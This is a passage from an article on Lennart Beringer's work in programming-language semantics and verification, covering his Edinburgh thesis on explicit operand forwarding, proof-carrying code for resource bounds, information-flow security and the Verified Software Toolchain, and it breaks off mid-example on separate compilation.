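# Lennart Beringer's career in programming-language semantics and software verification

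## Doctoral work at Edinburgh on the semantics of asynchronous processors, to 2002

Lennart Beringer is a computer scientist who works on programming-language semantics and software verification. He received his doctorate from the University of Edinburgh in 2002 and worked on certified mobile code there and in Munich. He then moved to Princeton University, where he helped build the Verified Software Toolchain, a set of tools for proving C programs correct. Much of his research concerns how to define exactly what low-level code does and how to prove that a method for checking it never gives a wrong answer.

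### Semantics, types and proofs

A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what each program in a language does when it runs. For the assignment `x := x + 1`, the definition might be the rule that a run starting with x = n ends with x = n + 1 and the rest of memory unchanged. An operational semantics describes execution as steps between states, as this rule does. In the structural form that Gordon Plotkin set out in 1981, the rule for a compound program builds on the rules for its parts, so one can prove a fact about all programs by induction on their syntax.

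A type system is a set of rules for accepting or rejecting programs before they run. Many type systems reject `1 + true`, because addition is not defined for truth values. A type system is sound if no program it accepts can run into the errors it is meant to exclude, and complete if it accepts every program free of those errors. Few type systems are complete. For example, a typical checker rejects `if true then 1 else 1 + true`, although the faulty branch never runs.

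Program logics can express more than most type systems, including what a program computes. Their statements usually have the form {P} c {Q}, called a Hoare triple after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It means that if P holds before the code c runs, and c finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 4} `x := x + 1` {x = 5} is true, but would be false if the 5 were a 6. A logic is sound if every triple its rules can prove is true according to the semantics.

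Beringer proved the theorems of his doctoral thesis on paper and left their formalisation to future research, but he relied on proof assistants for much of his later work. A proof assistant, such as Coq (now Rocq) or Isabelle, is software in which people build proofs that a small trusted program checks. To prove that n + 0 = n for every natural number, a user might choose induction on n, prove the case n = 0, and then prove the step from n to n + 1. The checker accepts the theorem only if each step follows from the rules. This is useful for proofs of soundness, which have many cases, some of which people overlook.

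### Forwarding without a clock

Beringer's thesis, *Asynchronous Queue Machines with Explicit Forwarding* (2002), applied semantics and type systems to processor hardware. In a 2014 interview, *Lennart Beringer on the Verified Software Toolchain*, Muehlhauser summed up the subject as "a language-based analysis of an idealized asynchronous processor architecture". The university's archive record gives July 2002 as the date and lists Colin Stirling as the advisor. Ian Stark joined the weekly meetings in the final year. Beringer thanked D. K. Arvind for introducing him to asynchrony and forwarding.

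Most processors have a central clock that keeps their components in step. An asynchronous processor has no such clock, so each component works at its own speed and exchanges signals with its neighbours when data are ready. In principle, this can save power and let the processor run at the speed of the average case, whereas a clocked design must allow for the slowest. Beringer did not argue for such hardware. He noted that engineers had confirmed most of the advantages only in isolation or for special-purpose applications, and that the designs need more transistors and are hard to test.

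Clocked processors also use operand forwarding. Suppose one instruction computes a + b and the next multiplies the sum by c. Without forwarding, the first instruction writes the sum to a register and the second reads it back, whereas forwarding sends the sum straight to the multiplier. One established method, Tomasulo's algorithm of 1967, broadcasts each result to all functional units (the parts of the processor that add, multiply or access memory), and each unit picks out the values it needs by matching tags. In an asynchronous processor, a broadcast forces the units to synchronise, which defeats the purpose of removing the clock.

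Endecott wrote in *Parallel Structures for Asynchronous Microprocessors* that forwarding paths harm performance because they require extra synchronisation, but that leaving forwarding out harms it too. To avoid this, he used explicit forwarding, in which an instruction names where its result should go. In his SCALP design, `add -> mul_b` adds two numbers and sends the sum to the second input of the multiplier.

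This moves responsibility from the hardware to the compiler. SCALP could run programs that deadlocked, overfilled an input, waited for an operand that never came, or gave different results depending on which unit finished first. Endecott listed several such programs and proposed remedies for some of the hazards, but Beringer pointed out that Endecott essentially assumed programs would not contain the others.

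The usual methods of hardware verification establish that a processor agrees with its instruction-set specification whatever program it runs. They are not enough when forwarding is explicit, because correct execution then depends on the program as much as on the processor. Beringer therefore set out to classify programs by whether they use forwarding safely for a given model of the hardware.

### An assembly language with queues

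The thesis centres on an abstract machine called the asynchronous queue machine. It has several functional units side by side, among them an arithmetic unit (ALU), a multiplier (MUL) and a memory unit (MEM). Values travel between them through first-in, first-out operand queues, and reading a value removes it from its queue. The machine's assembly language, ALEF ("assembly language for explicit forwarding"), uses queue names where an ordinary assembly language uses register names. The instruction `add q1 q2 q3` removes the first value from each of q1 and q2 and puts their sum at the end of q3. An instruction may send its result to any queue but may read only from queues that belong to its own functional unit.

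Beringer's first semantics for ALEF executes one instruction at a time. A state consists of the contents of every queue and the memory. Writing the value a to a queue that holds the sequence w produces wa, and reading from a queue that holds aw removes a and leaves w. No rule covers reading from an empty queue, so a program that attempts it can neither take another step nor reach a final state, which is how the semantics represents deadlock.

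The types ignore values and the order of items, and count only how many items each queue holds. In the notation, which comes from linear logic, q1 ⊗ q2 ⊸ q3 is the type of code that consumes one item from q1 and one from q2 and leaves one in q3. The symbol 1 stands for no items at all. The calculation (2 + 3) × 4 makes a short example, if q1 and q2 belong to the ALU and q3 and q4 to the multiplier:

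| Instruction | Unit | Type | Queues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] `ldc 2 q1` | MEM | 1 ⊸ q1 | q1: 2 |
| [2] `ldc 3 q2` | MEM | 1 ⊸ q2 | q1: 2, q2: 3 |
| [3] `ldc 4 q4` | MEM | 1 ⊸ q4 | q1: 2, q2: 3, q4: 4 |
| [4] `add q1 q2 q3` | ALU | q1 ⊗ q2 ⊸ q3 | q3: 5, q4: 4 |
| [5] `mul q3 q4 q5` | MUL | q3 ⊗ q4 ⊸ q5 | q5: 20 |

Here `ldc` loads a constant. The sum, 5, goes to the multiplier through q3 and never enters a register.

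Two rules combine the types of single instructions. One adds the same untouched items to both sides of an instruction's type, so the addition also has the type q1 ⊗ q2 ⊗ q4 ⊸ q3 ⊗ q4. The other joins two pieces of code if the first leaves exactly the items that the second needs. Instructions [4] and [5] together therefore have the type q1 ⊗ q2 ⊗ q4 ⊸ q5. The whole program has the type 1 ⊸ q5, which means that it can start with empty queues and ends with one item in q5. Such a type resembles a Hoare triple in which P and Q concern only queue lengths.

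Without instruction [3], nothing supplies the item that the multiplication needs from q4. The type 1 ⊸ q5 is no longer derivable, and the program's most general type becomes q4 ⊸ q5. A checker that requires programs to start with empty queues therefore rejects it. Beringer used a similar example, `ldc 4 q2` followed by `add q2 q1 q1`, which deadlocks at the addition if q1 starts empty but finishes with 9 in q1 if q1 starts with 5. Some mistakes leave a program with no type whatever the starting state. For example, `mul q1 q4 q5` would read from a queue that belongs to the ALU.

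For programs without jumps, Beringer proved that the types fit the semantics exactly. Write shape(C) for the number of items in each queue in state C. The theorem has two halves:

- Soundness: if t has type A ⊸ B and shape(C) = A, then running t from C leads to exactly one final state D, and shape(D) = B.
- Completeness: if running t from C leads to D, then t has the type shape(C) ⊸ shape(D).

The proof first covers the rules for reading and writing, then each kind of instruction, and finally whole programs by induction. Completeness is achievable because straight-line code performs the same reads and writes whatever the values are.

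The type system is stricter for programs with jumps. Its rules follow a method that Raymie Stata and Martín Abadi had devised for Java bytecode, and require each block of code to leave exactly the items that the next block needs. A loop must therefore consume as many items from each queue as it adds, since the number of times it will run generally cannot be determined in advance. An algorithm finds the types of the blocks or reports that none exist.

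### Several instructions at once

Real processors overlap instructions, so Beringer gave ALEF a second semantics. Instructions wait in line at their functional unit, and the first in each line runs as soon as its operands arrive. The model makes no assumption about how long any unit takes.

Under this semantics a well-typed program can give the wrong result. For example, if q1 holds 2 and q2 holds 3, running `add q1 q2 q3` and then `ldc 1 q3` in program order leaves q3 holding 5 and then 1. If the memory unit finishes first, q3 holds 1 and then 5. Completeness also fails. With 3 in q1 and nothing in q2, the program `add q1 q2 q3`, `ldc 2 q2` deadlocks in sequential execution because the addition lacks an operand. In the distributed model the load can run first, and the program finishes with 5 in q3.

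Beringer left the hardware model unchanged and narrowed the set of acceptable programs. The alternative of holding some units back until others catch up tends to bring back the central control that asynchronous design removes. He called a program safe if every result of distributed execution is also its result in sequential execution. An extended type system collects ordering constraints, which require any two instructions that write to the same queue to run in program order. A separate analysis must then show that the constraints hold. This is often easy, because two instructions on the same unit cannot overtake each other. In other cases, the analysis uses the flow of data between instructions. If all the constraints hold, the program is safe when started in any state that matches its type. Because the two stages are separate, a compiler writer can later accept more programs by using a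 more powerful analysis, without changing the types.

Hardware queues also have a finite length, so overflow is another hazard. Beringer showed how to compute the smallest queue capacities that a program needs. He then added registers, which instructions can read repeatedly, and extended the types to cover them.

### Choosing between queues and registers

In the second half of the thesis, Beringer had the compiler decide which values go through queues. Reading from a queue destroys the value, so a value is suitable for forwarding if every path through the program uses it exactly once. All the instructions that might use it must also run on the same functional unit. Other values go into registers.

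A dataflow analysis finds the suitable values by working backwards through the program and recording, at each point, how many uses of each variable lie ahead. A variable is unsuitable if one branch uses it once and the other never does. Beringer proved the analysis sound with respect to a semantics that restricts when a program may read and write its variables. He also proved that the translation into ALEF preserves the program's meaning and always produces well-typed code.

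Fixing the destinations in advance can require extra instructions. In a loop that repeats `j = j*k` and is followed by `j = j-1`, the product goes back to the multiplier on every pass except the last, when it goes to the ALU. Forwarding hardware can choose the destination each time, but ALEF needs an extra instruction after the loop to move the value. Programs also depend on the processor's layout, so existing code needs a new type check if a designer assigns a queue to a different unit.

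To see how often forwarding would apply, Beringer wrote a prototype compiler that took Java virtual machine code as input. He ran it on 14 of the 15 methods in the Java version of Linpack, a benchmark that solves linear equations. The Java virtual machine keeps intermediate results on a stack, and he tried two ways of turning the stack into variables, one with a variable for each stack position and one with a new variable each time an instruction pushes a value.

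| Average over the methods | One variable per stack position | One variable per push |
|---|---|---|
| Stack variables suitable for forwarding | 57.3% | 100% |
| Fall in register reads | 23.2% | 65% |
| Fall in register writes | 20.9% | 62% |

In the second version no method needed more than six queues. For the method `dgefa`, register reads fell from 206 to 80.

These figures show that the opportunities exist, but they show little about speed or energy. The prototype replaced floating-point arithmetic with integer operations on symbolic data and did not fully model method calls or objects, so its output could not run meaningfully. The counts come from stepping through each instruction once. The choice of input also helped, since most Java virtual machine instructions remove their operands from the stack, and values that disappear on first use are suited to a queue. One hope behind the work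 was to lower power consumption in phones and other mobile devices, but this assumed that queues can be more energy-efficient than large register banks. Beringer wrote of "modest experimental evidence".

The dblp bibliography *Lennart Beringer* lists two conference papers related to the thesis. "Typing Assembly Programs with Explicit Forwarding" appeared in 2001 at TACS, a symposium on the theory of software, and contains an earlier version of the thesis's material on sequential and distributed execution. "A Programming Language Based Analysis of Operand Forwarding", a seven-page paper, appeared in 2003 at CHARME, a conference on hardware design and verification. By then Beringer was working mainly on other subjects. During the last months of his doctorate he already had a post on Mobile Resource Guarantees, a European project on mobile code, and he thanked its leaders, Don Sannella and Martin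 Hofmann, for giving him time to finish.

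## Certified mobile code at Edinburgh and Munich, 2002 to about 2010

After his doctorate, Beringer worked on mobile code, which people download, often from unfamiliar sources. Phones in the early 2000s had little memory, and a downloaded game could use all of it. In *A program logic for resources*, Aspinall, Beringer and colleagues (2007) considered this worse for the user and the network operator than a game that miscalculated the score.

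A digital signature does not solve the problem because it only identifies the sender, and a program from an honest sender can still have bugs. A phone can track how much memory a program uses and stop it at a limit, but Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices* that this wastes the work already done, that the tracking itself uses resources, and that programmers must write code to recover from the interruption. They wanted to determine whether a program would stay within the limit before it starts.

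### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code is delivered with a proof that it has a stated property, and the recipient checks the proof before running the code. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced the idea in 1996. The sender does the hard part, because a proof can be difficult to find but easy to check. Aspinall and colleagues compared this with Rubik's cube, which is hard to solve although anyone can see whether it has been solved.

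The recipient does not need to trust the sender. If someone tampers with the code, it passes the check only if the proof still fits, in which case the altered code has the property too. The recipient must still trust the proof checker, the logic and the virtual machine that runs the code, but these are the same for every program.

Mobile Resource Guarantees (MRG), a three-year project at Edinburgh and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich, applied this idea to memory. Its prototype worked as follows:

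1. A programmer writes a program in Camelot, a functional language close to OCaml.
2. The compiler works out how much memory each function needs. It translates the program into an intermediate language called Grail and then into Java bytecode, and produces a certificate, which is a proof script for Isabelle.
3. The sender transmits the bytecode and the certificate together.
4. The recipient's software turns the bytecode back into Grail and runs Isabelle on the certificate.
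5. If the proof is correct and the proved bound is within the recipient's limit, the program may run.

The bound on a program's resource use depends on the size of the input, while the limit depends on the device. In *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, Aspinall and MacKenzie therefore separated the "guaranteed policy", which comes with a proof, from the "target policy", which describes the device. This lets the sender package a program once for many devices.

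### Grail

Among the papers that dblp lists is "Grail: a functional form for imperative mobile code" (2003), by Beringer, Kenneth MacKenzie and Ian Stark. As the title suggests, one can read the same Grail code as a functional program or as bytecode. The following example, in simplified notation, adds up the numbers from n down to 1:

```
fun loop(n, s) =
  if n = 0 then s
  else let s = s + n
       in let n = n - 1
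          in loop(n, s)
```

In the functional reading, `loop` is a function that calls itself, and each `let` introduces a new variable that hides the old one of the same name. The call loop(3, 0) leads to loop(2, 3), loop(1, 5) and loop(0, 6), and returns 6. In the bytecode reading, n and s are storage slots, each `let` overwrites a slot, and the last line jumps back to the label `loop`.

Two restrictions make the readings agree. The call must be the last thing the function does (a tail call), so there is nothing to return to. Its arguments must also have the same names as the function's parameters, so the machine has no values to copy before the jump.

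Reading Grail as a functional language makes proofs easier, because ordinary bytecode has little structure and leads to awkward rules. Each Grail expression also expands into a fixed sequence of bytecode instructions, which makes resource use easier to analyse. Grail covered Java's objects, fields and methods, but not exceptions, arrays or threads.

### Counting resources in the semantics and the logic

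The semantics of Grail defines what a computation costs as well as its result. Its statements have the form

E ⊢ h, e ⇓ h′, v, p

which means that if the variables have the values in E and the heap (the memory that holds objects) is h, then the expression e produces the value v, leaves the heap h′ and uses the resources p.

For example, suppose p counts bytecode instructions and x is 2. The expression `let y = x + x in y` produces 4 and takes five instructions: three for the addition (load x, load x again, add), one to store the sum in y, and one to read y. The statement is therefore {x = 2} ⊢ h, e ⇓ h, 4, 5.

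A separate table, called a resource algebra, determines what p measures. It assigns a resource value to each kind of expression, so the same semantics can count instructions, record which methods a program calls or track the greatest depth of nested calls. Heap use can be measured without a table by comparing the sizes of h and h′, because the semantics has no garbage collection.

Aspinall, Beringer and colleagues (2004) built a program logic on this semantics in *A Program Logic for Resource Verification*. The 2007 article is a longer version that adds a logic for termination. The main judgement is Γ ▷ e : A, where A is a statement about E, h, h′, v and p together. For the expression above, A could be "h′ = h, v is twice the initial value of x, and p = 5".

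To express that x grows by one, a Hoare triple needs an extra variable to hold the old value, as in {x = a} `x := x + 1` {x = a + 1}. A single assertion can instead refer directly to the states before and after the run. The project had first tried a Hoare-style logic and found it much harder to use.

Γ contains assumptions about recursive calls. To prove that a function satisfies A, one proves that its body satisfies A, assuming that the calls inside it do. The soundness proof justifies this assumption by induction on the height of the derivation in the semantics, since in a run that finishes, each inner call has a shorter derivation than the call that contains it.

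Aspinall and colleagues proved two theorems about the logic in Isabelle:

- Soundness: if the rules prove e : A, then A is true of every run of e that finishes.
- Completeness: if A is true of every run of e that finishes, then the rules can prove e : A.

To prove completeness, they defined the strongest specification of e, which is true of exactly the runs that the semantics allows. They showed that this specification can always be proved with the rules, and that every other true assertion about e follows from it by logic. The theorem is relative because it assumes any fact of arithmetic or set theory needed for that last step, and no proof system can prove all such facts. Completeness mattered in practice because the project planned to build further type systems on the logic, including some not yet designed.

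Because this logic covers only runs that finish, a program that allocates memory for ever satisfies the claim that it uses no memory. The termination logic addresses this by having the user supply a quantity that shrinks with each recursive call and cannot shrink for ever. The team recognised that termination can be too strong a requirement, because some background processes should run indefinitely within a fixed amount of memory.

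### Copying and reversing a list

In one example, the team proved that appending one list to another takes a constant number of instructions, plus 35 instructions and one new heap object for each element of the first list. They solved the constraints by hand to find these figures, and proofs of this kind typically took hundreds of steps. A sender could not be expected to produce such a proof for every program, so MRG derived its proofs from types.

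Consider a Camelot function that reverses a list. It moves through `xs` and puts each element at the front of `out`, which starts empty:

```
let reverse xs out = match xs with
    Nil -> out
  | Cons(x, rest) -> reverse rest (Cons(x, out))
```

`Nil` is the empty list, and each `Cons` occupies one cell of memory. This version leaves the original list intact and builds a reversed copy, so reversing a list of n elements needs n new cells.

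If the programmer writes `Cons(x, rest)@_` in the second branch, the program releases the old cell as soon as it has read the contents. The cell goes to a freelist, a store of unused cells from which the next `Cons` takes its memory. For the list 1, 2, 3, the smallest sufficient freelist develops as follows:

| Still to reverse | Result so far | Free cells when copying | Free cells when reversing in place |
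|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | empty | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| empty | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The compiler infers this difference and records it in the types, using a method by Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost. The project's guide, *Using the PCC Infrastructure*, gives types for a function of this kind, which in simplified notation are:

- Copying: 0, list(1) → list(0) → list(0), 0
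- In place: 0, list(0) → list(0) → list(0), 0

The number in brackets is the number of free cells per element. The first number is a fixed amount needed before the run, and the last is a fixed amount left over after it. In the copying version, each element of the first list needs one free cell to hold the new `Cons`, so a list of n elements needs 0 + 1 × n cells.

The same method works for whole programs. Aspinall and colleagues analysed one that reads n strings, converts them to a list of integers and sorts it without destroying the unsorted list. The inferred bound was 2n cells, n for the conversion and n for the sorting.

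### From types to proofs

Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Mobile Resource Guarantees*, the project's evaluation paper of 2005, explained the step from types to proofs with a smaller system that handles only fixed amounts. Write D(m, n) for the assertion that if the freelist has at least m cells before the code runs, it has at least n afterwards. Three of the rules are:

- `Cons(x, y)` satisfies D(1, 0).
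- If e₁ satisfies D(m, n) and e₂ satisfies D(n, k), then running e₁ and then e₂ satisfies D(m, k).
- A match that releases its cell satisfies D(m, n) if the `Nil` branch satisfies D(m, n) and the `Cons` branch satisfies D(m + 1, n). The extra 1 is the released cell.

These rules prove that in-place reversal satisfies D(0, 0). The proof assumes that the recursive call does too. The `Nil` branch allocates nothing, so it satisfies D(0, 0). The `Cons` branch builds one cell, which is D(1, 0), and then makes the recursive call, which is D(0, 0), so the whole branch satisfies D(1, 0). The match rule requires this when m and n are both 0.

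The same argument fails for copying, because each call would need one more cell than the call inside it, so no fixed number could work for every call. The full system solves this with its per-element numbers.

Each D rule is a theorem of the general program logic, so reasoning about heaps and pointers is needed only once, in the rule's proof. After that, Isabelle can follow the typing derivation and apply one theorem for each expression. The remaining steps are mostly simple arithmetic and facts about sets, which Isabelle proves by itself. Beringer, Hofmann, Alberto Momigliano and Olha Shkaravska developed the version with per-element numbers in "Automatic Certification of Heap Consumption" (2004). Its abstract, reproduced in the *PCC Reading List* (2007), describes the method as "replaying typing derivations in a theorem prover".

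Releasing cells is dangerous if another part of the program still uses the old list, since the next `Cons` may overwrite it. The team prevented this with linear typing, which lets a program use each variable at most once. That restriction also rules out many harmless programs, such as one that measures the length of a list and then reverses it in place. The 2004 paper also outlined a more permissive system.

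### What the prototype could do

Sannella and colleagues concluded that the project had met three of its four objectives: a logic for resources, checkable certificates and a way to generate them automatically. Work had only started on the fourth, a method for cases where a full proof is too large to send or too hard to find. The sender and recipient would instead exchange several rounds of evidence until the recipient was confident enough.

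The certificates were about 22–32% of the size of the code, close to the 20% commonly quoted as acceptable. They were this small partly because they were Isabelle scripts, which relied on Isabelle to fill in much of the detail. As a result, the recipient had to run and trust all of Isabelle. The team found this adequate for a prototype on fairly powerful computers, but it was a poor fit for the phones and smart cards that had motivated the project.

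Automatic certification was limited to Camelot programs whose memory use had a linear bound. A Java programmer could use the logic, but had to write the proof by hand. Execution time was harder to predict than memory use, because Java bytecode leaves out too much of what the processor does.

The freelist also let the team avoid reasoning about the garbage collector, which most Java programs rely on. Research on that problem has continued. *Will It Fit?* (Moine, Charguéraud and Pottier, 2025) presents a logic for bounding the heap space of concurrent programs that use garbage collection.

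### Munich and MOBIUS

Beringer moved from Edinburgh to Hofmann's university, LMU, at some point between 2005 and October 2008. He was already working on MRG at Edinburgh in 2002, and the evaluation paper of 2005 gives Edinburgh as his affiliation. So does the journal article of December 2007, but it grew out of a technical report from July 2005, so the affiliation may have been out of date. In October 2008, Albert, Barthe and colleagues (2008) listed him under LMU in their *Report on certificate format and certificate generation*. These papers do not establish exactly when he joined or left LMU.

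The 2008 report came from MOBIUS, a four-year European project that began in September 2005. MOBIUS extended proof-carrying code from Camelot to Java, and from resource use to the flow of confidential information. It used Coq instead of Isabelle.

Albert and colleagues found that no kind of certificate was best for every purpose. With a foundational certificate, the recipient trusts only the core of Coq, the formal model of the Java virtual machine and the statement of the policy. But someone must first define the type system or analysis in Coq and prove it sound, which takes considerable work. Other certificates are easier to produce and check, but require the recipient to trust the analysis itself.

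The logic also had to change to cover Java. Aspinall and colleagues expected it to need a model of the stack where bytecode keeps intermediate results, and invariants that hold throughout a run. Such an invariant can limit memory use even in a program that never finishes. Beringer and Hofmann's "A Bytecode Logic for JML and Types" (2006) brought together two ways of stating properties of Java code: type systems and JML, a notation for annotating the code with specifications. Beringer, Hofmann and Mariela Pavlova followed it in 2007 with "Certification Using the Mobius Base Logic".

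### Secure information flow

A program with access to private data should not reveal it through its public output. The obvious leak is an assignment such as `l := h`, where h is secret and l is public. The following program never copies h, but leaks it all the same:

```
l := 0
if h = 1 then l := 1
```

If h is either 0 or 1, l ends up equal to h. The secret leaks through the branch because the value of h determines whether the second assignment runs.

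Security here usually means noninterference, which requires that any two runs that start with the same public values also end with the same public values, whatever the secrets are. The program above fails this test because a run with h = 0 ends with l = 0 and a run with h = 1 ends with l = 1.

A type system can enforce noninterference by forbidding assignments to public variables inside a branch that depends on a secret. Like most type systems, it also rejects some harmless programs, such as `if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 1`, which always sets l to 1.

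Noninterference compares two runs of a program, whereas an ordinary program logic describes one run at a time. In "Secure information flow and program logics" (2007), Beringer and Hofmann showed how typing derivations for information flow could still produce proofs in an ordinary logic, much as the heap types had in MRG. dblp lists entries for this work and the bytecode logic in the 2008 *Archive of Formal Proofs*, a collection of proofs checked in Isabelle. A 2009 paper with Robert Grabowski dealt with security levels and policies that can change while a program runs.

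Beringer returned to the subject in "End-to-end Multilevel Hybrid Information Flow Control", which he presented alone at the APLAS conference in 2012, after he began working with Andrew Appel at Princeton. Hybrid methods analyse a program before it runs and track its data during the run. The two-line program shows why tracking alone can fail. When h is 0, the assignment `l := 1` never runs, so a monitor that follows only the executed assignments detects no leak, yet an observer who finds 0 in l knows that h was not 1.

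## The move to Princeton and the Verified Software Toolchain, to 2014

Beringer moved from Munich to Andrew Appel's group at Princeton University. The exact date is unclear, but his papers gave Princeton as his affiliation by 2012. The project page of Princeton's *Verified Software Toolchain* includes a paper he wrote alone in July 2010, so he may have arrived around then, although the group could have added the paper later. He co-chaired the third International Conference on Interactive Theorem Proving, held in Princeton in August 2012, and according to dblp edited its proceedings with Amy Felty. Muehlhauser listed him as an Associate Research Scholar in May 2014.

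Appel had spent part of the 2000s on a form of proof-carrying code in which the proof checker comes with a proof of soundness. His group was now building the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), which applies the same standard to C. A proof about C source code may not hold for the running program if the verification tool has a bug or the compiler translates the code wrongly. The VST addresses the first problem with a program logic that the group proved sound in Coq. It relies on CompCert, Xavier Leroy's C compiler, to address the second. Leroy and others proved in Coq that CompCert preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles.

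Much of the logic is older than Beringer's first paper with the group. Appel and Sandrine Blazy published a separation logic for C minor, one of CompCert's intermediate languages, in 2007. Aquinas Hobor, Appel and Francesco Zappa Nardelli dealt with concurrent programs in 2008, and Hobor and Robert Dockins developed the underlying mathematical models with Appel in 2009 and 2010. Appel alone wrote the 2011 paper that presented the VST as a whole. Judging by authorship, Beringer contributed mainly to an automatic prover called VeriStar and to the theory of compiling a program in separate pieces in the years up to 2015.

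He also co-wrote the project's book, *Program Logics for Certified Compilers* (Appel, Dockins and colleagues, 2014). The title page of the 2013 manuscript lists the eight authors as "Andrew W. Appel with" Dockins, Hobor, Beringer, Josiah Dodds, Gordon Stewart, Blazy and Leroy. The publisher credits the chapter on CompCert to all eight, so the credits do not show which of them wrote it.

### From C source to assembly

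Verifying a program with the VST takes five steps:

1. CompCert's first phase translates the C program into Clight, a simpler subset of C. For example, `for` and `while` loops both become a basic infinite loop with explicit exits.
2. The user writes a specification for each function, consisting of a precondition P and a postcondition Q.
3. The user proves in Coq that each function body meets its specification. Tactics, which are small programs that carry out routine proof steps, do some of the work.
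4. The soundness theorem converts this proof into a fact about how the Clight program runs.
5. CompCert compiles the program, and its own correctness theorem extends the fact to the assembly code.

The fact in step 4 is that the program is safe. Beringer, Stewart and colleagues, in *Verified Compilation for Shared-memory C* (2014), defined safety by counting steps:

- Every state is safe for 0 steps.
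- A state is safe for n steps, where n > 0, if the program has halted and Q is true, or if it can take a step to a state that is safe for n − 1 steps.

Soundness means that if the rules prove {P} c {Q}, then c is safe for every n when it starts in a state where P holds. So c either runs for ever or halts with Q true. It cannot get stuck, which is how the semantics represents errors such as following a pointer to freed memory.

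The VST guarantees safety and partial correctness, but not that a program finishes. Users must still check that the specification describes what they want. They must also trust Coq's proof checker, CompCert's model of the assembly language, the assembler and the processor. They don't need to trust the definition of Clight in the same way, because CompCert's theorem applies to the assembly program itself.

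### Separation logic and the frame rule

Ordinary Hoare logic handles pointers badly because two pointers may hold the same address. Suppose `*x` is 1 and `*y` is 2, and the program runs `*x = 5`. A proof that `*y` is still 2 must first establish that x and y differ, and in a program with many pointers, it needs such a fact for every pair.

Separation logic builds these facts into its notation. The assertion x ↦ 1 describes a piece of memory with exactly one cell, at address x, containing 1. The assertion P ∗ Q, where ∗ is called the "separating conjunction", is true of a memory that can be split into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. So x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2 implies that x and y are different addresses.

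The frame rule uses this to extend a proof about a small piece of memory to a larger one:

If {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}, provided that c does not assign to any variable in R.

R is the frame, the part of memory that c leaves alone. The following function swaps the contents of two cells:

```c
void swap(int *x, int *y) {
  int t = *x;
  int u = *y;
  *x = u;
  *y = t;
}
```

If x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2 holds at the start, the proof goes through the body one statement at a time. Each statement touches one cell, and the frame rule carries the other across unchanged:

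| Statement | Cell it touches | Frame | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `t = *x` | x ↦ 1 | y ↦ 2 | x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2, and t = 1 |
| `u = *y` | y ↦ 2 | x ↦ 1 | x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2, t = 1 and u = 2 |
| `*x = u` | x ↦ 1 | y ↦ 2 | x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 2 |
| `*y = t` | y ↦ 2 | x ↦ 2 | x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 1 |

The last two rows leave out t and u, which do not change. The result is the triple {x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2} swap(x, y) {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 1}. A proof about a caller that also uses a cell z ↦ 7 can apply the frame rule again, with z ↦ 7 as R, to show that z still holds 7 without examining the body of `swap`. The code would also work for the call `swap(x, x)`, but the specification does not cover that call because x ↦ 1 ∗ x ↦ 2 can never be true.

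The logic also excludes unsafe memory access. A statement may read or write a cell only if the current assertion includes that cell. Freeing the cell removes it from the assertion, so no rule then permits another access.

The VST's version of the logic can express more than this example shows. Beringer said in the interview that it needs advanced features to describe locks in programs with several threads. The specification of a lock includes an assertion about the memory the lock protects, and this memory may contain other locks with assertions of their own.

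### VeriStar

Proofs in separation logic often require the user to show an entailment, meaning that one assertion implies another, for instance that a cell pointing to a list forms a longer list. In *Verified Heap Theorem Prover by Paramodulation* (2012), Stewart, Beringer and Appel presented VeriStar, a program that automatically decides entailments about linked lists. Appel's shape analyser VeriSmall, which checks how a program uses lists, calls VeriStar during this analysis.

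Write lseg(a, c) for a list segment that starts at a and ends at c, without cycles. One of their examples is the entailment

a ≠ c ∧ b = d ∧ a ↦ b ∗ lseg(b, c) ∗ lseg(b, d) ⊢ lseg(a, c)

On the left, a points to b, a list runs from b to c, and another runs from b to d. The task is to show that the whole memory is then a list from a to c. VeriStar assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

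1. Since b = d, it replaces b with d. The memory is now a ↦ d ∗ lseg(d, c) ∗ lseg(d, d).
2. A list without cycles from d to d must be empty, so a ↦ d ∗ lseg(d, c) remains.
3. If a ≠ c, this memory is a list from a to c, which VeriStar assumed it was not. So a = c.
4. But the left side includes a ≠ c, which is a contradiction, so the entailment is valid.

Stewart and his co-authors wrote VeriStar in Coq's own programming language and proved it sound, meaning that if it answers "valid", the entailment is true. They did not prove that it is complete or that its main loop always finishes. Instead, they limited the number of rounds the loop can run. They considered soundness more important because an attacker could exploit a false "valid", but not a failure to find a proof.

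Through the proof, Stewart and colleagues found errors in the algorithm they had started from, which Navarro Pérez and Rybalchenko had published. Two of its rules split a list from x to z into a list from x to y and a list from y to z. The two pieces join into a list from x to z only if z is not an address inside the first piece, since otherwise there is a cycle. The published rules left out the information needed to rule out such a cycle. Navarro Pérez and Rybalchenko confirmed the counterexample and had independently found corrected rules. The errors probably did not affect their own prover, SLP, but Stewart and colleagues could not check this without its source code.

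They also compared VeriStar's speed with that of three unverified provers on 209 entailments from the verification of real list programs and 22,000 harder, artificial ones.

| Prover | Time for the 209 entailments | Artificial entailments solved within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Smallfoot | 0.013 s | 21,483 |
| VeriStar | 0.019 s | 18,610 |
| SLP | 0.049 s | 21,981 |
| jStar | 0.180 s | 8,757 |

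VeriStar was fast enough for typical programs but behind the best provers on harder problems. It could reason only about single cells, list segments and equalities, not about trees or arithmetic. The program was 2,297 lines long and its proofs 13,575. The team estimated that the soundness proof took a couple of person-months, and would have taken a couple of person-years for the same algorithm written in C.

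### Modules that share pointers

CompCert's original theorem covered whole programs, but programmers usually compile C files separately and link them afterwards. The following two files simplify an example from Beringer and Stewart's 2014 paper:

```c
/* File 1 */
void fill(int *p);
int total(void) {
  int kept = 1, sent = 0;
  fill(&sent);
  return kept + sent;
}

/* File 2 */
void fill(int *p) {
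  int h = 4;
  *p = h;
}
```

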